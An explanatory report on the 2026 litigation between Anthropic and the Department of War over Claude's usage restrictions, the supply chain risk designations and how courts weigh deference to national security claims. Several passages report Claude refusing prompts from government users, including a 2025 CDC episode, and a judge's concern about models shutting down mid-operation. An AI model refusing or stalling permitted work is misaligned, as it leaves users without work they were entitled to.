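# How US courts weigh AI developers' safety commitments against national security claims

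## The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War

AI developers limit what customers may do with their models, and some keep those limits in place when the customer is the US military. A government that regards such a limit as a danger to national security can stop buying from the developer, bar other contractors from using its products on government work, or try to force it to supply the model on other terms. The developer can sue, and the outcome depends on procurement statutes, constitutional rules about free speech and fair procedure, and how much weight judges give to the executive's view of a security risk.

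Most of the direct evidence on how US courts weigh AI developers' safety commitments against national security claims comes from one dispute. In early 2026, after Anthropic refused to let the military use its Claude models for two purposes, the Department of War (DoW, the name the Department of Defense has used for itself since September 2025) designated the company a "supply chain risk". This is a formal finding that a supplier endangers government systems, and it allows officials to exclude the supplier from procurement. Anthropic took the dispute to two courts. A federal trial court in California ruled for the company in March and August, but the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled for the government in April and September.

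### Three forms of safety commitment

A safety commitment is a limit a developer places on its model for safety reasons. Developers can impose one through training, monitoring tools or a contract, and the choice affects who can lift the limit and who can tell whether it holds.

A language model learns patterns from huge quantities of text, and its developer then trains it further to behave in some ways and to decline certain requests. This training changes the model itself, so a customer who receives the model also receives these dispositions. In the D.C. Circuit's September 2026 decision in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Judge Gregory Katsas gave the example of biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons, which Anthropic has disabled Claude from making. Anthropic also trains Claude on a written "constitution" of general principles, including respect for privacy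 and political freedom.

Monitoring and blocking tools run alongside the model to look for harmful activity as it happens, and some can intervene. A contract term is only a promise by the customer. Developers collect such promises in a usage policy. A usage restriction is a clause in that policy that forbids certain uses, whether or not any software enforces it.

The commercial version of Claude has all three layers. Claude Gov, the models for national security users that DoW has used through partner companies' platforms since March 2025, has more limited safeguards. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin's August judgment in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes them. Claude Gov's monitoring tool records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the tool cannot block a request or change what the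 model does. The usage policy for DoW work is looser than the commercial one and permits uses such as offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It has always forbidden mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which the model could select a target and launch a strike by itself. Both restrictions are purely contractual. Anthropic cannot enforce them by technical means or directly see how the Department uses Claude.

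The two courts' accounts differ on training. The D.C. Circuit stressed that limits built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. In the California case, the government repeatedly cited a 2025 episode at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in which Claude refused some prompts. Judge Lin attributed those refusals to the agency's use of the commercial model instead of the one tailored for government. But Anthropic had also trained the government model, Claude Gov, and no one could tell from the contract everything that might affect its behavior. The dispute began over contract wording, but much of the government's later case concerned what Anthropic might put into the model.

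### The demand for "all lawful uses"

Before the dispute, the Department of War had treated the two restrictions as unremarkable. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Department's counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Department awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

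In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Department of War (DoW) discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a DoW platform. The Department told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and accept a clause letting DoW, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could cause. He also argued that AI made surveillance possible in ways existing law did not foresee, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Amodei offered several times to help the Department move to another supplier.

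On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy memorandum that required an "any lawful use" provision in every Department of War contract for AI services. In its April 2026 order in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the D.C. Circuit quoted Hegseth's further instruction that the Department use models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. The policy rests on a serious principle, that the law already limits what the armed forces may do and elected officials answer for the choices made within those limits. A supplier that forbids certain missions gains a say in operations that nobody gave it, and commanders must plan around how the supplier interprets its own restrictions.

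Michael cited two incidents to show that the worry was practical. By his account, Anthropic's leaders told the Department at a negotiating meeting on December 4, 2025, that officials would have to call the company in real time to seek an exception to one of the restrictions. Later, an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in a military operation during a conversation with a software vendor. Judge Lin treated it as undisputed that Amodei had told the Department, before the government acted against Anthropic, that the company did not object to that use. The D.C. Circuit majority took the incident more seriously. It saw a dispute over whether the contract barred the use, which left the Department unsure that Claude would perform as needed.

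The argument was public by then. Amodei published an essay in January calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and discussed the subject in a *New York Times* interview on February 12. Press reports quoted Hegseth as saying DoW would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

Amodei and Hegseth met on February 24. According to a declaration by Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, which the government did not contest, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that DoW had other vendors who would never hold a veto over it. He then gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to agree to "all lawful uses." If it did not, DoW would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Department, the Department's partners and every other agency. Or DoW might compel Anthropic to supply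 Claude without the restrictions by invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defense. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential. Amodei answered publicly on February 26 that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give the access DoW wanted.

### The posts of February 27 and the designations of March 3

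President Trump acted first, announcing on his social media platform, Truth Social, at 3:47 p.m. on February 27 that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology. Departments that already relied on it, such as DoW, would have six months to phase it out. He threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company did not help with the transition.

A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic on X of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. He directed DoW to designate the company a supply chain risk and declared that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could do any business with it. As written, that ban had nothing to do with the security of military systems. It would have barred a firm that sold boots to the Army from using Claude to run its payroll. Agencies began to comply the same day. The General Services Administration,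 which buys for much of the government, suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI service, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude. The Treasury followed on Monday, March 2.

The formal paperwork came after the announcements. Michael completed a four-page risk memorandum on March 2, and Hegseth signed determinations under two different laws on March 3. Anthropic received a letter about its designation on March 4. Anthropic (2026) noted in its appeal brief that it did not receive one of the two determinations until March 19. Negotiations continued after Hegseth signed the designation. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here." On March 5, the Department's chief information officer told its components to remove Anthropic's products from all DoW systems within 180 days.

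### Why the case went to two courts

One of the laws Hegseth used is 10 U.S.C. § 3252 (Section 3252), a defense procurement provision that originated in 2010. It lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from certain sensitive systems that DoW uses for national security purposes. Congress did not assign challenges under Section 3252 to a particular court, so Anthropic sued in a federal district court, the trial court where such cases usually begin. Anthropic relied on the Constitution and the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute that lets courts review agency actions. The same lawsuit challenged the President's post and Hegseth's, since neither relied on the other procurement law.

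That other law is 41 U.S.C. § 4713 (Section 4713), part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It defines supply chain risk in similar but not identical words. In this law, Congress did specify which court hears challenges. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explained when the case began that a company that receives notice of an exclusion has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit. The statute bars any other judicial review of action taken under Section 4713.

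Anthropic filed in both courts on March 9, but neither could settle the whole dispute. Judge Lin had no power over the Section 4713 designation. The D.C. Circuit could review that designation but not Judge Lin's rulings, which are appealed to the Ninth Circuit in San Francisco. The two courts therefore examined largely the same events but had authority over different government actions.

### What kind of ruling each court gave

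The D.C. Circuit's April ruling neither denied an injunction, as press reports have often said, nor reversed the injunction Judge Lin had granted two weeks earlier. The four rulings are easier to compare once their procedures are clear.

On March 26, Judge Lin granted a preliminary injunction, which orders a party to stop doing something while a lawsuit runs. To get one, a party must show, among other things, that it is likely to win and likely to suffer harm that money cannot later repair. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) bars the defendant agencies from carrying out the President's directive and bars DoW from enforcing Hegseth's post or the Section 3252 designation. It does not require DoW to use Claude, and DoW can still switch to other suppliers by lawful means. Judge Lin delayed the order for seven days so the government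 could seek emergency relief. The government appealed on April 2 but did not ask for an emergency stay, and the injunction took effect.

A stay pending review suspends the official decision itself until the court has finished reviewing it. Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for one. The test for a stay resembles that for an injunction, with four considerations that include the strength of the case and the harm to each side. On April 8 the court refused the stay. The judges called the legal questions "novel and difficult" and declined to address the merits at that stage. They agreed that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, and they expedited the case, with oral argument on May 19. They did not decide whether the 2018 law allows them to grant a stay, a point the government had raised. As the law firm Jones Walker stressed at the time, the order did not come from an appeal of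 Judge Lin's ruling. It left in force her injunction against the other designation.

A judge can grant summary judgment, which ends all or part of a case without a trial, when the parties have no genuine dispute about any fact that matters and the law favors one side. Both Anthropic and the government asked for it in California. Judge Lin heard argument on July 30 and ruled on August 27. Parloff (2026) live-blogged the hearing in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*. Anthropic won on all but a few points. Judge Lin rejected its separate claim that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers, and ruled for certain agencies that had taken no relevant action or only interim measures.

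The September decision decided two petitions for review, which ask an appeals court to set aside an agency's action without going through a trial court. The judges work from documents and briefs, with no witnesses. Anthropic filed the second petition, No. 26-1162, after the government answered its request for reconsideration in June, and the court combined it with the first. Judge Neomi Rao joined Katsas's opinion, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

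| Date (2026) | Court | Statute | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 26 | N.D. California | Section 3252, plus the two posts | Must the government hold off while the lawsuit runs? (preliminary injunction) | Yes: Anthropic was likely to win on speech, fair process and administrative law |
| April 8 | D.C. Circuit | Section 4713 | Should the court suspend the designation during its review? (stay pending review) | No: interference with military procurement during a conflict outweighed one company's financial loss |
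| August 27 | N.D. California | Section 3252, plus the two posts | Were the government's measures lawful? (summary judgment) | No, on most claims: they punished protected speech, denied prior process and went beyond the statute |
| September 25 | D.C. Circuit | Section 4713 | Was the designation lawful? (petition for review) | Yes, 2–1: DoW had ample support for finding a risk, and acted on a refused contract term, not on speech |

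The April and September rulings both favor the government, but only the September ruling decides whether the designation was lawful. Similarly, the August judgment replaced Judge Lin's March prediction with a final ruling.

### Where the litigation stands

On October 13 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, either before the same three judges or en banc, meaning before the full court. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argued that the majority gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that the ruling conflicts with precedent and the California judgment. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, an entry in a public database of court cases, listed the matter as ongoing in mid-November. On November 20 Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit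 Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, still treated the petition as open and thought the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court appears to have issued no order on the petition by early December.

The Ninth Circuit put the government's appeal (No. 26-2011) from the March injunction on hold in April to wait for the D.C. Circuit case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* records that the government must file a motion in the Ninth Circuit within 21 days after the D.C. Circuit case is resolved. That period ended on October 16 if the September decision counts as the resolution, but it has not begun if the rehearing petition leaves the case unresolved. The appeal was still open in October, though a final judgment has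 since superseded the interim order it concerns.

It is less clear whether the government has appealed the August judgment itself. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported on August 28 that an appeal was expected. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse mentioned none in its October 19 summary, but the government still had a week left in the usual 60-day period for filing one.

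For now, Anthropic has a judgment against the President's government-wide ban, Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with the company and the Section 3252 designation. Judge Lin refused the government's request to delay the judgment for seven days. The Section 4713 designation still stands. It keeps Claude out of DoW's own contracts and out of other contractors' work for the Department, but those contractors can still use Claude in work for other customers.

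## What deference to national security judgments means

Judge Lin and the D.C. Circuit majority both accepted that courts owe the executive some deference on national security, yet they reached opposite results on largely the same events. Deference means giving weight to the executive's judgment instead of deciding the question independently. Judges use the word for at least four different practices, and the government may be entitled to one without being entitled to the others.

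### Four kinds of deference

In a hypothetical case, a developer's model will not help select targets for cruise missiles. The Secretary of War bars the company from all defense work, saying the model might fail in combat, and the company sues.

The court might refuse to decide the case, holding that judges cannot review the exclusion. The company would then lose regardless of the evidence. This is the most complete form of deference and now the rarest. Courts apply it mainly to security clearances and to statutes that leave a decision entirely to one official's opinion, and even in those cases they usually hear constitutional claims.

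If a court does take the case, it might accept the Secretary's prediction that the model could refuse an order at a critical moment. Courts readily accept such predictions of danger. The government need not wait for a failure, but it needs some evidence from which a reasonable person could expect one.

The company might then concede the danger but challenge the remedy, arguing that if the model is unreliable, the Department can stop buying it without forbidding other contractors to use it. Courts give the executive wide latitude to choose its means when Congress has granted a broad power, but much less when the measure restricts an American's speech or liberty.

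Finally, the Secretary might argue that "supply chain risk" covers a supplier that openly refuses certain work. The executive's position is weakest here because this is a claim about what a statute means, and since 2024 federal courts have had to decide such questions for themselves.

### Refusing to decide

The leading case is *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan was a laborer at a Navy facility that refitted Trident nuclear submarines, and his job required a security clearance. The Navy denied him one, citing convictions for assault and illegal gun possession, two earlier convictions he had left off his application, and past drinking problems. Without the clearance, he lost the job. Egan appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' cases, and the Supreme Court had to decide whether the Board could examine the Navy's reasons for denying the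 clearance.

In Department of the Navy v. Egan (1988), the Supreme Court held by five votes to three that the Merit Systems Protection Board could not review the Navy's reasons for denying an employee a security clearance. The majority said that nobody has a right to a clearance. It called predicting who might betray a secret "an inexact science at best" and left that judgment to the agency responsible for the secrets. The Board could check that the job required a clearance and that the Navy had followed its procedures, but little more.

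Government lawyers cite *Egan* well beyond security clearance cases, because the opinion also describes courts as traditionally reluctant to intrude on the executive in military and national security affairs. The same sentence makes an exception where Congress has provided otherwise, as it has for Section 4713. Congress sent challenges under that section to the D.C. Circuit and instructed the court to set aside an exclusion that lacks substantial support in the record. *Egan* would probably be an obstacle for a developer challenging the Department's revocation of its facility clearance, but a developer excluded under Section 4713 gets a ruling on the merits, as Anthropic did.

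Four months after *Egan*, the Court set another limit on deference in *Webster v. Doe* (1988). The CIA had dismissed an employee who had disclosed that he was gay. The statute let the agency's director dismiss any employee whenever the director "shall deem" it necessary or advisable for the country's interests. The Court held that judges had no standard for reviewing such a decision under ordinary administrative law. But it let the man's constitutional claims go forward, because Congress had not clearly barred courts from hearing them.

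When the government limits disclosure of its determination under Section 3252, the statute bars federal courts from reviewing action taken "under such authority". A Lawfare analysis argued that this phrase might refer only to the decision to withhold information, which would leave the designation itself open to challenge. The question mattered little in practice in the California case because, as Judge Lin noted, the government had filed its entire administrative record on the public docket.

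### Predictions of danger

The clearest example of courts accepting predictions is *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). A human rights group and its allies wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party, which the State Department lists as a terrorist organization, how to use international law and petition the United Nations. They had similar plans for the Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka. Federal law makes it a crime to give such organizations "material support", which includes training and expert advice. The group argued that the First Amendment protected teaching peaceful methods.

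The Humanitarian Law Project lost at the Supreme Court, six to three. Chief Justice John Roberts accepted the view of Congress and the State Department that even peaceful help could free up resources for violence and lend a terrorist group legitimacy. The government did not have to prove that the lessons the Project planned to give would lead to an attack. But the Court rejected the government's argument that the case concerned only conduct, not speech, and applied a more demanding test than the government wanted. It deferred to the executive's assessment of the danger but not to its reading of the Constitution. Roberts also wrote that national security concerns "do not warrant abdication of the judicial role", a line Judge Lin quoted against the government in August.

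*TikTok v. Garland* (2025) applied the same approach to technology. In 2024 Congress passed a law that would in effect shut TikTok out of the United States unless its Chinese parent, ByteDance, sold it. TikTok had about 170 million American users, and the government feared that China could obtain their data. The Supreme Court assumed that the law burdened speech and applied intermediate scrutiny. Under that test, a measure must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and must not burden much more speech than necessary. The Court upheld the law without dissent.

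TikTok objected that no one had shown that China had ever used the app in this way. The Court replied that the government needed only a reasonable inference from substantial evidence, and the government had evidence of ByteDance's obligations under Chinese law. The Court also declined to require milder measures, such as restrictions on data sharing. It based its decision on the public record, not on the classified evidence the government had offered.

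The two cases mean that "it has never happened" is a poor answer to a claimed risk, and that a developer does better to argue that no evidence connects the company to the danger. In both, the feared harm would have come through a foreign organization that the political branches had already identified as hostile. In Anthropic's case, the government had to supply that link itself.

*New York Times v. United States* (1971) shows that courts give the government's predictions of harm much less weight when it wants to stop publication. The *Times* and the *Washington Post* had obtained the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American decisions about Vietnam. The Nixon administration asked courts to forbid further articles, predicting grave damage to diplomacy and the war effort. The Supreme Court ruled six to three for the newspapers because the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying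 censorship in advance. Justice Potter Stewart believed that some of the disclosures would probably harm the national interest, but he voted for the newspapers because he could not say that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage.

Justice John Marshall Harlan's dissent is one of the purest statements of the opposing view. He would have had judges check that the subject fell within the President's foreign affairs power and that the head of the responsible department had personally found a danger, but not reassess the harm themselves. If that test governed supply chain designations, Hegseth's signature would nearly have decided the case. But no statute supported the claim Harlan was considering, and several justices in the majority thought it important that Congress had declined to give the executive the power it wanted.

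### The choice of means

*Trump v. Hawaii* (2018) is the government's best precedent for claiming latitude in how it responds to a risk. President Trump had restricted entry by nationals of eight countries, six of them with Muslim majorities, after an interagency review of how well foreign governments shared information about travelers. An immigration statute lets the President suspend the entry of any class of foreigners whose admission he finds would be "detrimental to the interests of the United States". The challengers argued that the order was too broad for its stated purpose and, citing Trump's campaign statements, that its real motive was hostility to Muslims.

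The Court upheld the order, five to four. Roberts read the statute as giving the President discretion over whose entry to suspend, when, and for how long. On the constitutional claim, he was willing to consider the President's statements. But he asked only whether the policy could reasonably rest on a security purpose apart from any religious hostility, a test that almost any plausible justification would pass.

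The decision helps the government less against an American company than it first appears. It concerned the admission of foreigners, where courts have long applied unusually light review, and a statute with very few conditions. Section 4713 requires a written finding that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available", so Congress required the Secretary to justify the choice of means too. *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, pressed this point before the D.C. Circuit in May, arguing that if a model did not meet the government's needs, the government could simply not buy it.

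*Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004) concerned a far harsher measure, the detention of an American citizen without charge. Afghan forces allied with the United States captured Yaser Hamdi in 2001, and the US military held him as an enemy combatant for more than two years. The government's evidence was a declaration by a Defense Department official with no first-hand knowledge of the capture. The government argued that a court should ask only whether that declaration, if true, would justify detention.

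Eight of the nine justices would not let the government keep holding Hamdi on those terms, though for different reasons. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's controlling opinion, written for four justices, accepted that Congress had authorized the detention of enemy fighters in Afghanistan. But to check that the government had detained the right person, it required that a citizen held as an enemy combatant be told the factual basis for that classification and have a fair chance to rebut it before a neutral decision-maker. As concessions to the military, the government could rely on hearsay, and its evidence could start with a presumption in its favor.

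In its analysis of the Anthropic dispute, Just Security, an online law and policy forum, proposed a rule of thumb that fits these cases, which is to ask whether the government has made an operational judgment or imposed a legal sanction. Deciding which tools run on military systems is operational and deserves substantial deference. Pressing third parties to shun a supplier is a sanction, and a court should check that it fits the risk for which Congress granted the power. The distinction explains why even Judge Lin left the Department free to stop using Claude. It is harder to apply to the Section 4713 designation, because banning other contractors from using a product in defense work can penalize the supplier and also be the only way to keep that product out of a weapon system.

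### Who decides what a security statute means

Under *Chevron* (1984), judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute it administered, even if they would have read the law differently. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* by six votes to three in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), a challenge by herring fishermen to a federal rule that made them pay for the observers on their boats. The Court held that the Administrative Procedure Act requires courts to use their own judgment about what a statute means. Judges may still find an agency's interpretation persuasive, especially if it is long-standing and draws on technical knowledge, but they need not adopt it.

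*Loper Bright* contains no exception for national security, but it recognizes that Congress sometimes gives an agency discretion, either expressly or through flexible words such as "appropriate". The court must then determine the limits of that discretion and check that the agency reasoned properly within them. Security statutes are full of such words, so the government has a strong incentive to describe a dispute about meaning as a dispute about discretion. Its May brief in the D.C. Circuit took this approach. *Pentagon Defends Anthropic Security Risk Label At DC Circ* (Setty, 2026) summarizes the brief as arguing that Hegseth acted well within his statutory discretion.

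Whether *Loper Bright* applies to a security statute depends on the statute's wording, sometimes on a single verb. The CIA statute in *Webster* depended on what the director "shall deem" necessary, and the immigration statute in *Trump v. Hawaii* on what the President "finds". Section 4713 falls between those laws and an ordinary regulatory statute. The agency head must determine in writing that an exclusion "is necessary to protect national security by reducing supply chain risk", which leaves room for judgment about necessity. But Congress itself defined supply chain risk in a long list of acts, such as sabotage, extracting data and introducing unwanted functions, and that definition does not depend on the agency head's opinion.

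A court applying *Loper Bright* to such a law should therefore first decide for itself what counts as a supply chain risk, and then ask, with deference, whether the Secretary could reasonably find one. If the Secretary excluded a developer for doubling its prices, on the theory that high prices "disrupt" military systems, the Secretary's expertise would not justify the exclusion, because the theory misreads the definition. If the Secretary instead excluded a developer after learning that a foreign intelligence service had recruited two of its engineers, the definition would plainly cover sabotage by those engineers, and a court would be reluctant to second-guess the Secretary's judgment of how likely it was. The case of Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term is difficult because the parties disagree about which of these examples it resembles.

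### The argument for deference and its weak points

Advocates of deference usually rely on five premises. They do not all support the same kind of deference.

Expertise is the most familiar reason for deference. Military officials know how operations fail and what harm a failure does, while judges mostly do not. Judge Katsas gave this reason full weight in September. According to Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), he wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. But particular people have expertise on particular subjects, and a court should ask whether those people made the judgment. The Department's regulations for Section 3252 call for a risk assessment by its intelligence under secretary. Emil Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the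 time, assessed Anthropic instead. Michael said that reorganizations had moved responsibility for AI risk to his office, which may be true, but the regulation had not changed.

The executive also has information it cannot safely reveal. A judge may rule wrongly without that evidence, but demanding it in open court may do damage. This is a good reason to close proceedings but a weaker reason to take the government's word, since judges can read classified documents in private, and Congress provided for this in challenges under Section 4713. Secrecy is also no reason to defer when the government's whole case is public, as it was in California.

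Urgency is a reason to let officials act first, since a hearing beforehand might come too late if a supplier really were about to corrupt a targeting system. But urgency does not settle how much a court should believe those officials months later, when there has been time to gather evidence. Section 4713 similarly lets an agency head facing an urgent threat "temporarily delay" notice to the supplier, who has a chance to respond once the urgency has passed.

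Political accountability may be the strongest premise for deference in a dispute over AI. Voters can remove a President who leaves the country exposed, but not a federal judge or the chief executive of a software company. Hegseth contrasted the Commander-in-Chief and the American people with "unelected tech executives" in a February 27 post. If private developers set the limits on lawful military action, the public loses some control over its armed forces. The best reply is that elections are a poor check on how the government treats one unpopular company, and constitutional rights exist partly for that reason. Accountability also depends on information. Section 3252 requires the Secretary to tell congressional committees which less intrusive measures were considered and why they were rejected. Judge Lin found that Hegseth's six identical letters to Congress contained no such discussion.

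The remaining premise is that wrongly blocking a security measure may lead to deaths, while wrongly upholding one may only lose a company revenue that it can earn back. The D.C. Circuit weighed the harms in much this way in April when it refused Anthropic a stay. But this comparison can understate the harm of wrongly upholding a measure and overstate the harm of wrongly blocking one. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court accepted the military's claim that Japanese Americans on the West Coast were dangerous, and the government held more than 100,000 people in camps. Evidence later emerged that officials had withheld reports contradicting the claim, and in *Trump v. Hawaii* the Court repudiated the decision. Excluding an AI developer does far less harm, but it also affects people outside the company. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told Judge Lin that the government's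 actions would discourage experts from speaking about the technology's risks. A mistaken ruling against the government also does much less harm if the government can still buy from someone else, as it could under Judge Lin's ruling.

Expertise is the only reason for deference that has much bearing on what a statute means, and after *Loper Bright* it entitles an agency only to respectful consideration of its reading. The need for speed supports giving officials a wide choice of means in the first days of a crisis. Expertise and the consequences of error together make a good case for accepting predictions, provided that the official making them has looked at the evidence. Nearly 150 former judges argued in a supporting brief to the D.C. Circuit that courts should not defer simply because the executive invokes national security, according to Foretek's *Ex-Judges Say Anthropic Case Doesn't Merit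 Court Deference* (2026).

### When Congress has acted itself

Technology companies have challenged federal bans on security grounds before, and the record is poor for those that Congress singled out by name.

In September 2017, the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove products made by Kaspersky Lab, a Russian antivirus company, reasoning that Russian intelligence could exploit antivirus programs' deep access to computers. Three months later, Congress passed a statute forbidding any part of the federal government to use Kaspersky products. Kaspersky challenged both bans. It argued that the statute was a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a named person or company without trial, which the Constitution forbids.

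In *Kaspersky Lab v. Department of Homeland Security* (2018), the D.C. Circuit rejected the challenge because the law reasonably served a clearly nonpunitive purpose, protecting government networks. Congress did not have to show that Kaspersky had helped Russian spies or choose the least burdensome remedy. The court never examined whether the Department's earlier order rested on adequate evidence, because Kaspersky lacked standing (the concrete stake a party needs to sue) to challenge it. Striking down the order would not have helped the company while the statute stood.

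Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, also lost in court. In 2018 Congress barred federal agencies from buying equipment made by Huawei and its rival ZTE, and from contracting with firms that relied on it. A federal court in Texas upheld the law in *Huawei Technologies USA v. United States* (2020). It reasoned that nobody has a constitutional right to federal contracts and that Congress could try to keep a foreign government out of American networks without that counting as punishment.

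Courts defer more in these cases partly because the government acts with the combined authority of Congress and the President when the two agree, an idea that goes back to Justice Robert Jackson's opinion in *Youngstown* (1952). Congress can also hold hearings and gather far more evidence than a four-page memorandum can contain. Most importantly, a statute aimed at a company removes the company's best arguments. The company can no longer argue that an official exceeded the powers Congress granted, because Congress itself made the decision, or that the reasoning was arbitrary, because the Administrative Procedure Act applies to agencies and not to Congress. It is left with constitutional claims, which are harder to win.

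When an agency acts alone, companies can raise all those arguments again. Two other Chinese companies, Xiaomi and Luokung, won preliminary injunctions in 2021 against Defense Department designations that Congress had authorized only in general terms. But Huawei lost a second case, *Huawei Technologies USA v. FCC* (2021), when the Fifth Circuit upheld a Federal Communications Commission rule that stopped carriers from spending certain federal subsidies on equipment from companies the Commission considered security threats. The court relied on *Chevron* to accept the Commission's view of its own powers. The decision remains a precedent on those powers, but a court interpreting a new statute could no longer reason in the same way.

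Anthropic's case belongs with the agency cases. Congress wrote Sections 3252 and 4713 in general terms, years before the dispute, and attached conditions to both. The government can fairly say that Congress wanted the executive to be able to act quickly against risky suppliers, but not that Congress itself found Anthropic dangerous. If Congress passed a law forbidding the Department of War to buy any model with usage restrictions, a developer would be in a much weaker position than Anthropic has been. The law would not name any company, so even the bill of attainder argument would be difficult, and the developer would probably have to rely on the First Amendment.

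### How the two courts described the deference owed

Judge Lin acknowledged in her August judgment that the government "is certainly owed deference on weighty issues of national security". The government had argued for the most deferential review, on the grounds that predicting supply chain risk lay within the Department's special expertise. Lin answered that even "maximum deference" would not save the designation, because the government had offered no articulable reason to think that Anthropic would secretly sabotage its models. In her view, deference applies to a judgment drawn from evidence, not to a general loss of trust in a supplier that argues in public.

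Lin distinguished Anthropic's case from one the Ninth Circuit had decided earlier in 2026, when it sided with the administration against a federal employees' union that claimed an executive order was retaliation. Talking points issued with that order contained hostile remarks, but the order itself did not, and it had a legitimate basis in national security. Lin found that the government's actions against Anthropic were themselves hostile. She was also troubled that at the July hearing, the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no when she asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the President.

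The D.C. Circuit majority in September started from the premise that balancing the risks of a new technology was the Secretary's job. It still considered every claim, and held that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under the statute or the Constitution. The majority gave little weight to the language in Hegseth's post, writing that such rhetoric "seldom provides a sound basis for judging the lawfulness of federal executive ..." (quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, 2026).

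The two courts considered whether to defer to different predictions. Lin asked whether the evidence supported a fear that Anthropic would deliberately corrupt its product, and found almost no support for it. The majority thought it enough that the Department could not be sure Claude would "perform as needed and intended". Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the government, had made a similar criticism of the August judgment in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He agreed with Lin that invoking "national security" cannot end judicial review, but thought she gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates by reserving control over lawful military uses.

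The majority is closer to *Humanitarian Law Project* and *TikTok* on how much proof a prediction needs, since neither case required the government to show that harm had occurred. But the majority's approach is hard to limit. Every large language model behaves unpredictably at times, and in California the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. If uncertainty about performance is enough, the Secretary could exclude almost any AI developer, and any limit would have to come from the definition Congress wrote. Judge Henderson dissented because she concluded that the statute did not authorize the action against Anthropic, so, as *Reason* noted, she never reached the First Amendment claim.

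## Whether a usage restriction can be a supply chain risk

Courts require little proof that a danger is real, so a developer often does better to argue that Congress wrote the law for a different kind of danger. Section 3252 and Section 4713 define "supply chain risk" differently, which largely explains why one designation survived in court and the other did not.

### The two definitions

Section 3252 is the older law, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California traced its history in the August judgment. In 2010 a Senate committee worried that the technology industry had become so global that suppliers could slip counterfeit parts or malicious code into military networks. The Department's first instructions for using the law, from 2012, described the risk as "sabotage or subversion" by foreign intelligence services, terrorists or "other hostile elements".

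Congress passed Section 4713 at the end of 2018, a year after banning Kaspersky's products by name. The law gave agencies across the government a power much like the one DoW already had, but it defined supply chain risk differently.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose act creates the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| The act | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
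| The target | A national security system, such as one for intelligence, command or weapons | Information technology more generally |
| The effect | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" the system's function | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" the product's function |
| Findings the official must make in writing | Exclusion is necessary to reduce the risk, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same two findings |
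| Advance notice to the supplier | The statute does not require it | Required, unless an urgent security interest justifies delay |

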